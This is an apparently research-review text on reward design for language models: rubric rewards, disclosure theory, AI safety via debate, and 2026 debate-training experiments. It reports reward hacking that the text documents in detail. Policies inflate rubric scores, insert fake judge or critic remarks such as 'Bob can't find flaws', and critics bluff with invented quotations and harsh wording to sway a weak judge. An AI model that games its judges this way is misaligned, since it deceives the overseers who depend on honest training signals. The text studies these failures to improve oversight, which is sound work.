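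Rewarding precision can do harm even when the reference list is sound. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) trained small search agents with a reward for how much of the needed evidence they retrieved. An F1-style version, which also counted precision, lowered the share of exactly correct answers on all six benchmarks. The version without precision didn't lead to excessive searching. On HotpotQA, the agents made 2.60 searches per question with it and 2.52 without it. Half of their reward depended on the final answer, which probably helped keep searching in check.

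Tying coverage to a correct answer is a stronger defence. *LongTraceRL* (2026) gives credit for covering the listed points only if the final answer is right. When every attempt could earn this credit, the average benchmark score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, and the policy drifted towards listing names from the source text that looked like the expected ones. Its combined reward ended up higher because wrong attempts now earned something too, even though it did worse on both the listed points and the final answers.

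The weighting matters for the same reason. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) trains models to find the explanation that best fits a set of observations. Its reward is the average of three scores: whether the answer is correct, what share of the observations the reasoning addresses, and whether the reasoning runs from evidence to explanation or backwards from an assumed conclusion. The observations come from the question itself, so the model can't pad the list. But a wrong answer that addresses every observation and reasons from evidence to explanation scores 0.67, the same as a right answer that addresses half the observations and mixes the two directions.

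Both methods need an answer key, and the questions that called for a coverage reward in the first place don't have one.

### Rubrics for long answers

Developers who train models to write research reports use a more elaborate form of coverage reward based on a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one question. An AI judge scores the report on each criterion, and the reward adds up the weighted scores. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to search and write cited reports, the judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 per criterion. The coverage reward is the simplest rubric, in which every criterion is "mentions this point" and all weights are equal.

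Several designs add other rewards to keep the reports honest. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives the rubric the largest weight and adds smaller rewards for citation quality, format and sufficient use of search. The citation reward encourages the policy to support the points it lists. The search reward protects less, because the policy can game it as easily as any other bonus for searching.

*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) compares ways of combining coverage with grounding, meaning that sources support what the answer says. Rewarding grounding alone discourages unsupported claims but doesn't encourage the model to say much. If the coverage score is added to the grounding score, an answer with an unsupported claim still keeps its credit for coverage. Cancelling that credit whenever grounding fails prevents this. But a long report with one unsupported claim then loses all its coverage credit, just as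 a report full of invented claims would, which encourages the model to write less.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how policies game rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong AI judge checking its answers against rubrics. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three frontier models rejected.

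| Judge during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge looked usable. Measured against the majority verdict of the three frontier models, it wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of scientific ones. By the end of training, most of the credit the policy newly gained from this judge was undeserved. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on answers from a policy that has trained against it.

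The most common error, about a third of all cases, was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. The judges also credited claims that the answer never stated, and accepted anything on roughly the right topic. Both judges made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. Splitting two-part criteria into separate ones should remove some of these errors, though a longer list is more work for the judge.

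Training with a strong judge solved only part of the problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Every criterion in these rubrics had a positive weight, so the model could earn reward by adding good points but seldom lost any for adding bad ones.

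*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that penalising length isn't enough to fix the problems caused by training on rubrics. On its measure of how appropriate the answers were, the untrained model scored 54.1, and a model trained on rubrics scored 25.3 even after the researchers reweighted the criteria. A variant that wrote 42% less gave answers that were no more appropriate. Training a model to imitate the example answers released with the same rubrics raised the score to 66.3, so the low scores came from adding up criteria as a reward and not from the data.

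The paper's remedy is to combine related criteria into larger protocols. When both models had the same length limit, the protocol-trained model beat the ordinary rubric-trained one in 83% of the blind comparisons that produced a winner in medicine, and 79% in science. Having the judge weigh all the criteria together in one verdict worked nearly as well in conversation, but in science it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for the protocols.

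### Opponents who disclose

A rubric can't reveal an omission that the rubric's writer also missed. Another approach is to reward an opponent for finding what the answer left out. Economists studied this idea in the context of lawyers, lobbyists and rival firms long before anyone trained language models.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) asks when a decision maker can learn everything relevant from people who want to influence the decision. It assumes that these people can hide facts but can't fake them. Sometimes one interested party is enough. Suppose flats have energy ratings from A to E, and tenants know that every landlord has one. A landlord with an A shows it. Tenants then assume that a hidden rating is B or worse, so a landlord with a B does better by showing it too. The same reasoning applies down the scale until only landlords with an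 E hide their rating, so tenants can infer that any hidden rating is an E.

This works only if the tenant knows that ratings exist and understands why a landlord would keep quiet. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can make up for a less informed or less suspicious decision maker, provided that the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A tenant who has never heard of energy ratings will hear about them from the landlord across the street who has a better one. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition for full disclosure as a requirement that somebody wants the facts known, whatever they are. If every building in the street has the same damp problem, no landlord wants it known, so none will mention it.

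For language models, the hardest requirement to meet is that nobody can fake facts. An opponent that invents a fact can mislead the judge as badly as an answer that hides one, so the judge needs a way to check quotations and data. The opponent also has to know the missing fact. Two copies of the same model may both lack it, in which case making them compete won't reveal the omission.

### Why two advocates may search more than one neutral investigator

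The parties in that theory already know the facts. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers facts that somebody has to work to find. Tirole had sketched the argument in *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993) to explain why ministries and defence lawyers argue for one side instead of pursuing the public interest directly. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the model.

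Suppose a town can raise its speed limit, lower it or leave it alone. It should change the limit only if it has evidence for one change and none for the other. Searching for evidence on either side costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. The town can see the evidence but can't write a contract that depends on it, so what it pays can depend only on the decision.

Suppose the town hires one investigator and pays 5 if the limit changes in either direction. The investigator looks for evidence in favour of raising it and finds some, which is enough to earn the payment. Another search would cost 1 and have a 40% chance of finding evidence that cancels the first, in which case the investigator would lose the 5, so the investigator stops. If the town instead pays for leaving the limit alone, the investigator can earn the money by doing nothing.

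Now suppose the town hires two advocates, one for each change, and pays 5 to an advocate whose side wins. An advocate who searches wins if they find evidence and the other doesn't, and the chance of that is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. The expected payment is 1.2, which is more than the search costs, and an advocate who doesn't search earns nothing. So both search, and the town learns about conflicts in the evidence that the single investigator would never have uncovered.

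A policy that earns approval for a definite answer is in much the same position as the lone investigator. Once it has found a source that supports its answer, looking for contrary evidence can lower its reward but not raise it.

The argument is much weaker if the reward can depend on the evidence itself, because a designer can then reward one investigator for each finding, as coverage and rubric rewards try to do. But *Partisan Advocates*, which extends the theory to contracts based on the information provided, finds that agents with a stake in the result are still cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

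Timing can also weaken the incentive to search. If one advocate finds evidence early, the other can at best bring the decision back to no change, so a reward only for winning gives the other no reason to continue. Beniers and colleagues show that the town has to pay for a draw as well, at half the rate for a win, and that this lets advocates earn something without searching. The town can avoid paying for no work by letting one advocate finish before the other starts and basing the second advocate's payment on what the first found, but this leads to a slower decision or less searching. A critic who reads a finished answer is in the second advocate's position, and may need a reward for showing that the question is still open.

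### Debate before a judge who sees little

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems by having them debate an opponent. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum. After training, a user can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

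In one example, two agents debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but each agent has a reason to raise whatever the other left out.

Unlike the advocates in the speed-limit case, the debaters choose their own sides and may give the same answer. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that could be true in some settings and false in others.

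Debate also makes padding risky, because an agent can win by exposing a flaw in only one of its opponent's arguments. If each filler point has a 2% chance of being demonstrably wrong, an answer with 50 of them has a 64% chance of containing at least one that is. The same rule could unfairly defeat an answer that combines many weak but honest pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated.

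The theoretical case comes from the study of computation. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. The judge can't count them, but can ask her for the number in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. After about 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. More generally, if both players are perfect, a judge limited to fast computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and as much time as it needs. Without an opponent, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy, since people aren't algorithms and real debaters aren't perfect.

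Irving and colleagues ran an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. They first trained the judge, a small neural network, to recognise digits from random pixels. Two debaters then saw the whole picture, while the judge saw only the four or six pixels that the debaters took turns revealing. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them.

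| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar names its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to a digit accounts for more than two-thirds of the improvement with four pixels and about half of it with six. The honest debater can then pick pixels that separate the true digit from one named rival, instead of from all nine. The test was still demanding, because the honest debater was scored against the liar's best choice among the nine false digits. Speaking last also helped: with four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of games when the liar went first and 51.0% when the liar went second.

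The debaters chose each move with a search program that tried out thousands of continuations on the judge itself, not with a trained model. The experiment shows that honesty was usually the winning strategy in this game, but not that training would find it. The game also meets the conditions of Milgrom and Roberts almost perfectly, since the debaters have opposite interests, both know all the facts, and neither can falsify a pixel. A debate in words usually has no such safeguard against false evidence. Later researchers have trained language models to debate, with mixed results.

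Irving and colleagues raise two worries about debate that bear directly on omissions. A judge may reject a true objection that conflicts with what they already believe. A debate also follows one line of argument to its end, whereas many judgements depend on weighing several. An agent can summarise all the evidence and let its opponent attack any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues are confident in this only where the considerations combine simply, as in a sum. A coverage reward has the opposite weakness, because it rewards an agent for raising many considerations but not for identifying which of them decides the question.

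### Three ways to pay a critic

Debate rewards the critic for winning. A designer could instead reward the critic for each flaw that a later check confirms, or for moving the judge closer to the known truth. These three rewards encourage different behaviour, as some invented cases show. In each case, the judge starts out 60% confident that the answer is right. Under the first reward, the critic gets 1 point if it brings that confidence below 50% and loses 1 point if it doesn't. Under the second, it gets 1 point for each confirmed flaw and loses 1 point for each false alarm. Under the third, its score is the reduction in the judge's Brier loss.

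| Case | Judge's confidence | Pay for winning | Pay for confirmed flaws | Pay for moving the judge towards the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, and the critic supplies the fact it left out | 60% → 20% | +1 | +1 | +0.32 |
| Right answer, and the critic makes a false objection | 60% → 20% | +1 | −1 | −0.48 |
| Right answer, and the critic supplies a true but minor caveat | 60% → 55% | −1 | +1 | −0.04 |

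Rewarding a critic for winning does not require ground truth, so it is the only one of the three rewards that a designer can use on any question. But it also rewards the critic for convincing the judge that a right answer is wrong. Preventing this depends on the other debater being able to expose the false objection.

All-or-nothing wins also give a debater who is behind a reason to gamble on a confusing or false argument, since a narrow defeat is scored the same as a heavy one. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could instead give one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other the negative of that score, so that neither has reason to take a gamble that lowers its average score. They reject rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, because the two could agree on the same lie.

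Rewarding confirmed flaws requires a check that doesn't depend on how persuasive the critic is, such as running a program, looking up a citation or asking an expert. The penalty for false alarms sets how sure the critic should be before it reports a flaw. If a confirmed flaw earns 1 and a false alarm loses *c*, reporting a suspected flaw raises the expected reward when the chance that it is real exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. With no penalty, the critic should report everything it can think of, which is the listing exploit again. The critic will also favour flaws that are easy to confirm, such as a wrong page number, over harder ones, such as a missing line of argument. Weighting each flaw by how much it changes the conclusion would help, but someone would have to judge the size of that change.

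Designers can reward a critic for moving a judge towards the truth only on questions that have an answer key or a known outcome. This reward penalises false objections and is proportional to how much the critic helped. But a critic that knows the answer is right loses reward by mentioning a true caveat, and can gain reward by inventing support for the answer. The method therefore suits a designer who wants accurate judges better than one who wants critics to report everything relevant that an answer omits.

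Any of these rewards can be gamed if one model plays both answerer and critic and is trained on the sum of their rewards. The model could leave an obvious consideration out of its answer and then earn the critic's reward for finding it. A zero-sum reward prevents this because the answerer loses whatever the critic gains.

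## Training models by debate: results and how to balance the game

Training by debate doesn't require known correct answers, but both players may learn to fool the judge instead of exposing each other's mistakes. Most experiments before 2026 only tested whether reading a debate helps a judge choose between answers. Researchers have since trained strong models on the judge's verdicts, which shows what the players learn when they are rewarded only for winning.

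### How a round works

The fullest test so far is a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A round of their game has up to five steps:

1. The answerer reads a question, thinks in private and writes a solution ending in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the question and the solution, thinks in private and writes a critique.
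3. In some versions, the answerer writes a rebuttal.
4. The judge, a weaker model that the training never changes, reads everything except the private thinking and decides whether the original final answer is right.
5. The answerer's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest.

The judge gives eight separate verdicts on each debate. If six favour the answerer, the answerer earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The two rewards add up to 1, so neither player can gain unless the other loses.

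One model plays both roles under different prompts. To train a turn, the software keeps everything before it fixed, samples several versions of that turn, and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. Training therefore compares each critique with other critiques of the same solution.

After training, the developer keeps only the answerer's first response and discards the rest of the game. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as hard as possible, and they count the game as working if the first responses become more accurate and better behaved.

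### Measuring a judge that is being fooled

Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to measure how well the judge's verdicts tracked the truth. Simple accuracy is a poor choice because a judge that approves everything scores 70% when 70% of the answers are right. The MCC is calculated from four counts: right answers approved (*TP*), wrong answers rejected (*TN*), wrong answers approved (*FP*) and right answers rejected (*FN*).

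MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The table shows three invented judges, each ruling on 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

| Judge | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approval rate | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
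| Before training | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 70% | 80% | 0.52 |
| Fooled by persuasive answers | 68 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 93% | 73% | 0.25 |
| Fooled by harsh critiques | 20 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 21% | 49% | 0.28 |

The MCC falls whichever player is fooling the judge. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking.

### What debate training achieved

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

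Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run trained on the answer key.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, which amounts to two percentage points. The larger benefit was that accuracy levelled off near its peak and the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, whereas with the judge alone both fell after the peak while the reward kept rising. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't stop training at the right moment.

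The policy trained on the judge alone learned to write remarks as if the judge or an opponent had made them. About 90% of its solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. One problem concerned a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile while the boss keeps adding new ones. The policy assumed that the last letter would arrive just after lunch and be typed first, and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed that letter before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. The policy then filled its solution with comments such as "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the critic's name in the experiment, but this run had no critic. The judge retraced the steps and approved the answer.

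Policies trained by debate didn't pick up these habits, but they still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty. Their critics learned to point out skipped steps, which often convinced the judge, and to quibble over the problem's wording, which rarely did.

The two-point gain is less certain than the paper's figures suggest. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. They pooled four debate runs and three judge-only runs, and had a single run with the answer key. The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the answerer. Smaller updates probably delayed some of the hacking, so the critic may not be the only reason the curve stayed flat.

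### Rewards override instructions

Kenton and colleagues told some critics to act as an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and attacking only errors that changed the answer. They told others to present the strongest evidence against the solution. By the end of training, both groups quibbled and rarely conceded, because critics were rewarded when a solution was rejected, whether or not it was correct.

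Training also overcame prompts that told the answerer to give a convincing wrong answer, bringing its accuracy back to about the usual peak. Being right was evidently an easier way to win than hiding an error. This is a mild test, since a model prompted to mislead may be much easier to correct than one that has learned to mislead.

Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic for moving the judge towards the known correct verdict, whether that meant defending the solution or attacking it. The critic improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded it for correctly saying whether the solution was right, it learned well. This suggests that the critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones but had trouble getting the judge to agree. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts were too noisy.

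### Why the critic needed a word limit

In the first runs, which had no length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. The judge tended to believe the longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. When the critic always wins, the answerer can't learn, because good and bad solutions both get a reward close to zero.

Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further a text went over the limit. The limit didn't apply to the private thinking or the original solution. Training was stable at all three lengths, and peak accuracy was similar. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes dominated the game, but the answerer's accuracy didn't drop.

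A short critique can be enough in mathematics. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the answerer claimed a minimum value for an expression in three positive numbers. The critic explained in a few sentences that no such numbers could give this value, because an equation that needed three positive roots would then have only one real root. The judge correctly ruled against the answerer.

A 150-word limit on critiques may leave too little room to explain a subtle error, so the judge may accept a wrong answer. The critic also still gains from any trick that fits within the limit. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found critics writing in capitals and demanding that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw. They hope different rules or stronger judges will eventually allow longer critiques.

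### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their study with a smaller one, also from 2026, in which the critics learned to exploit the judge. The smaller study trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on the harder problems in MATH, a set of school competition questions, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the longer version of the game, the critic spoke again after the rebuttal.

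The answers became more accurate. With the weak judge, debate did better than the judge alone and worse than the answer key. But after about 50 training steps of the longer game, the judge began rejecting more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. It often agreed with the solution at first and then condemned it in the last turn, when the answerer could no longer reply.

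Answers could improve while the judge got worse because the answerer learns from the difference between how often right and wrong answers win, and that difference can persist when both win less often. In the invented example, harsh critiques cut the approval rate to 21%, but a right answer is still 25 percentage points more likely to be approved than a wrong one. With persuasive answers and no critic, the difference is only 14 points. A harsh critic can therefore give the answerer a better training signal than an easily persuaded judge would, as long as the judge approves some right answers.

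The two studies' findings are more alike than their headlines suggest, since critics in both exploited the judge when unconstrained. In the smaller experiment, each turn could run to 768 tokens, several times the DeepMind limit. Kenton and colleagues also note that the other study's model could already solve most of the MATH problems, which they think is why its researchers weakened it by restricting its reasoning. The problems Kenton and colleagues used left their model more to learn about both solving and criticising. The judges also differed in strength, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

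Letting the critic speak last probably made things worse in the longer game, but it can't explain the whole difference, because the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main version. Possible remedies include penalizing the critic when the answerer exposes a false objection and having both sides give their final statements simultaneously. The smaller study reports one set of runs from a single random seed, so its finding about accuracy needs to be replicated. The transcripts give firmer evidence of the critic's tricks.

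### Does the critic have to learn?

Debate training is harder than training with a judge alone, and much of the extra difficulty comes from training two roles that interfere with each other. It would be simpler to use an ordinary model as the critic and not train it.

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, suggests that this might work. The researchers used selecting the best of several samples as a stand-in for training, because it also favours whatever the judge rewards. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and had a weaker model judge the results. From its scores, they could calculate what would happen if the answerer submitted the highest-scoring of 10 or 20 solutions, and if the critic chose its critiques the same way.

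The experiments used 28 questions drawn from programming tasks, visual puzzles, and mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean. On the programming tasks, choosing the solution that the judge liked best made accuracy fall as the win rate rose. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging critiques brought no clear further gain on any of the three types of question. Arcadia Alignment says it is unresolved whether a stronger critic helps, since sampling noise would hide small gains.

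Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the critic alongside the answerer, because in preliminary runs debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone.

The results may disagree because training applies pressure for longer than selection does. Selecting from 20 samples can only find tricks that the model already uses on that question. Training over many questions can discover one trick that works on nearly all of them, such as faking remarks from the judge, and a frozen critic can't adapt to it. When Kenton and colleagues cut their training set to a fifth of its size, the reward on new problems fell more when they trained with the answer key than when they trained with the judge. They infer that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, selection on single questions will underestimate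 how much a critic needs to learn.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

A critic is useful only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge uses that information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested both conditions without any training. A strong model answered a programming task or a puzzle, the same model acting as a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge also ruled after hearing only the answerer's defence.

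The judges' score is macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores for "right" and "wrong" verdicts. If 60.8% of answers are right, a judge that approves them all has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checks for itself, no critic | Judge checks for itself, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
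| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of testing it. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Because there were only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues regard these two conditions for success as a hypothesis.

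Most of the gain came from the judge approving fewer wrong answers, which matters because approving them trains a policy to be persuasive. In the successful pairings, the critic cut the share of wrong answers approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in the share of right answers rejected.

In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and reported gains in five of eight pairings. They also found that the judges depended heavily on the critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is due to harder questions, on which critics make more mistakes. Even so, a judge that follows the critic this closely would be easy to exploit if training rewarded the critic for winning.

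In this experiment, the critic was free to agree and was not rewarded for attacking. The experiment therefore tests an honest second opinion more than it tests debate. Rebuttals made no difference, probably because a fair critique leaves little to rebut. In the other studies, the critic tried to win, and the value of a rebuttal varied.

| Study | Critic's aim | Effect of a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
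| Elasky and colleagues | Say whether the answer is right | None |
| Arcadia Alignment | Win, by selection | Better on programs and puzzles, worse on Lean proofs |
| Kenton and colleagues, usual judge | Win, by training | No advantage |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Win, by training | Better accuracy and a more reliable judge |

Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution. When the answerer was allowed to reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the usual judge had been with only a critique. Before making the game longer, a designer should therefore check whether the judge can tell a false critique from a true one without help.

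### Human judges

The first experiments with people used long stories that the judge hadn't read. Two debaters who had the text argued for different answers to a question about it and could show the judge verified quotations. The usual comparison was *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. In 2023, judges did better with skilled human debaters than with consultancy. Julian Michael, who worked on that study, recounts in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that Khan and colleagues found the same with AI debaters in 2024. Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

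Another 2024 study, led by Kenton, is often cited with these but used language models as judges. It found mixed results when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. Rahman and colleagues (2025) used disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and grouped their human and model judges by whether they started with mainstream or sceptical views.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known technologies such as mirror life, using a similar grouping. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. In the main condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while with consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

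The percentages correspond to 38 of 92 people, then 53. The rise is statistically significant, but the group is too small to show clearly that the final figure is above the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the improvement could come from people losing confidence in a false belief without learning the truth.

Models did less well than people as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Several other models showed no significant change. Results from human judges may therefore not carry over to a cheap model that replaces them.

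### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate relies on the critic being able to show where a false argument goes wrong. Sometimes the critic knows that a conclusion is false but can't find the error. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

For example, a computer can quickly establish that a 600-digit number isn't prime, but if the number is the product of two large primes, finding them may be beyond any computer. Suppose an answerer claims that such a number is prime, and supports this by claiming that it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. To win the halving game that Irving and colleagues used to explain debate, the critic has to pick the false half each time, so here it would have to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row.

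A dishonest answerer needs only to write a long argument with one well-hidden flaw, but the critic has to search the whole argument to find it. The judge can't solve this by distrusting any argument too long to check, because honest arguments can be just as long.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different game in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025). The prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to name the false one. The prover then picks an estimate that it says is too high or too low, and the game continues with that claim. In the factor example, the estimator can spread its doubt over both halves. If the prover doesn't know where the factors are either, it has no reliable way to show that an estimate is wrong.

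The guarantee for this game assumes stability, which means there must be an honest argument whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates of its parts. A long chain in which every step is essential isn't stable. If each of 200 true steps is given a probability of 99%, and the estimator multiplies them, the conclusion gets a probability of only 13%. An argument with several independent lines of support can tolerate such errors. The two players also need comparable computing power, and training has to get them close to their best play, which the mathematics doesn't ensure.

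None of the training experiments here tests this protocol. Elasky and colleagues note that the theoretical problem doesn't directly apply to their much simpler game. Short competition problems also give an answerer few places to hide a flaw, so the good results so far provide little evidence about obfuscation.

### From wrong answers to missing considerations

In a mathematics problem, one fatal error can settle the debate, and a critic can describe it in a few sentences. The judge decides whether the final answer is right, and can in principle check every step from what is on the page. Questions such as whether to lower the voting age have none of these features. An answer to such a question can mislead by leaving something out, even if every statement in it is true.

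A critic rewarded for winning could always find an objection, because every answer omits something. In the DeepMind study, quibbles rarely won because the judge could check whether the final number was still right. On an open-ended question, the judge would have to decide how much each omission matters, and a confident tone could sway that decision. The answerer's easiest defence would be to mention everything in advance, which is the listing exploit again. DeepMind's word limit wouldn't prevent this, because it applied to critiques and rebuttals but not to solutions.

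A designer could ask the judge a narrower question, such as whether the missing fact would change the conclusion, and require the critic to give a source that the software can check. The critic would then gain less by pointing out minor omissions, but the debate still wouldn't reveal a consideration that neither player knows. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to try debate on less clear-cut tasks, possibly treating a stronger model's answers as correct. Using those answers would test whether training satisfies the stronger model, which may overlook the same considerations as the players.

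The older reading experiments are closer to the problem of omission than the mathematics is, because their judges hadn't seen the story and the debaters could supply passages the other side had left out. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the text themselves, which suggests that much of the advantage came from the extra evidence.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found more direct support. Training models to win debates about these stories made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, while training single consultants made no difference. But when two consultants argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, the judge did about as well as with a debate. The judge seems to have gained more from hearing evidence for both sides than from the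 rebuttals.

For open questions, this evidence favours having two rewarded advocates search separately, and checking their quotations, before adding rounds of attack and reply. The theory of advocacy supports the same approach. But Arnesen and colleagues measured how well a judge chose between two given answers. It is still untested whether such a reward would also teach a model to include, in its own first answer, considerations it would otherwise omit.

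## Supervising the steps of an investigation

Two agents have to find the year a village church burned down. One searches the county archive, opens the parish register and reports the year written there, which is a clerk's mistake. The other guesses the right year without searching. If they are graded against an answer key, the first agent scores 0 and the second scores 1, so training teaches agents to guess instead of searching the archive.

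A process reward can give credit for the archive search and none for the guess. This requires a judge to decide whether each step was sensible given what the agent knew at the time. To avoid that work, many designs have software score each step by estimating how much it raised the chance of a right final answer, but *PRO-Step* (2026) points out that such scores also give credit to flawed searches that happen to precede a right answer.

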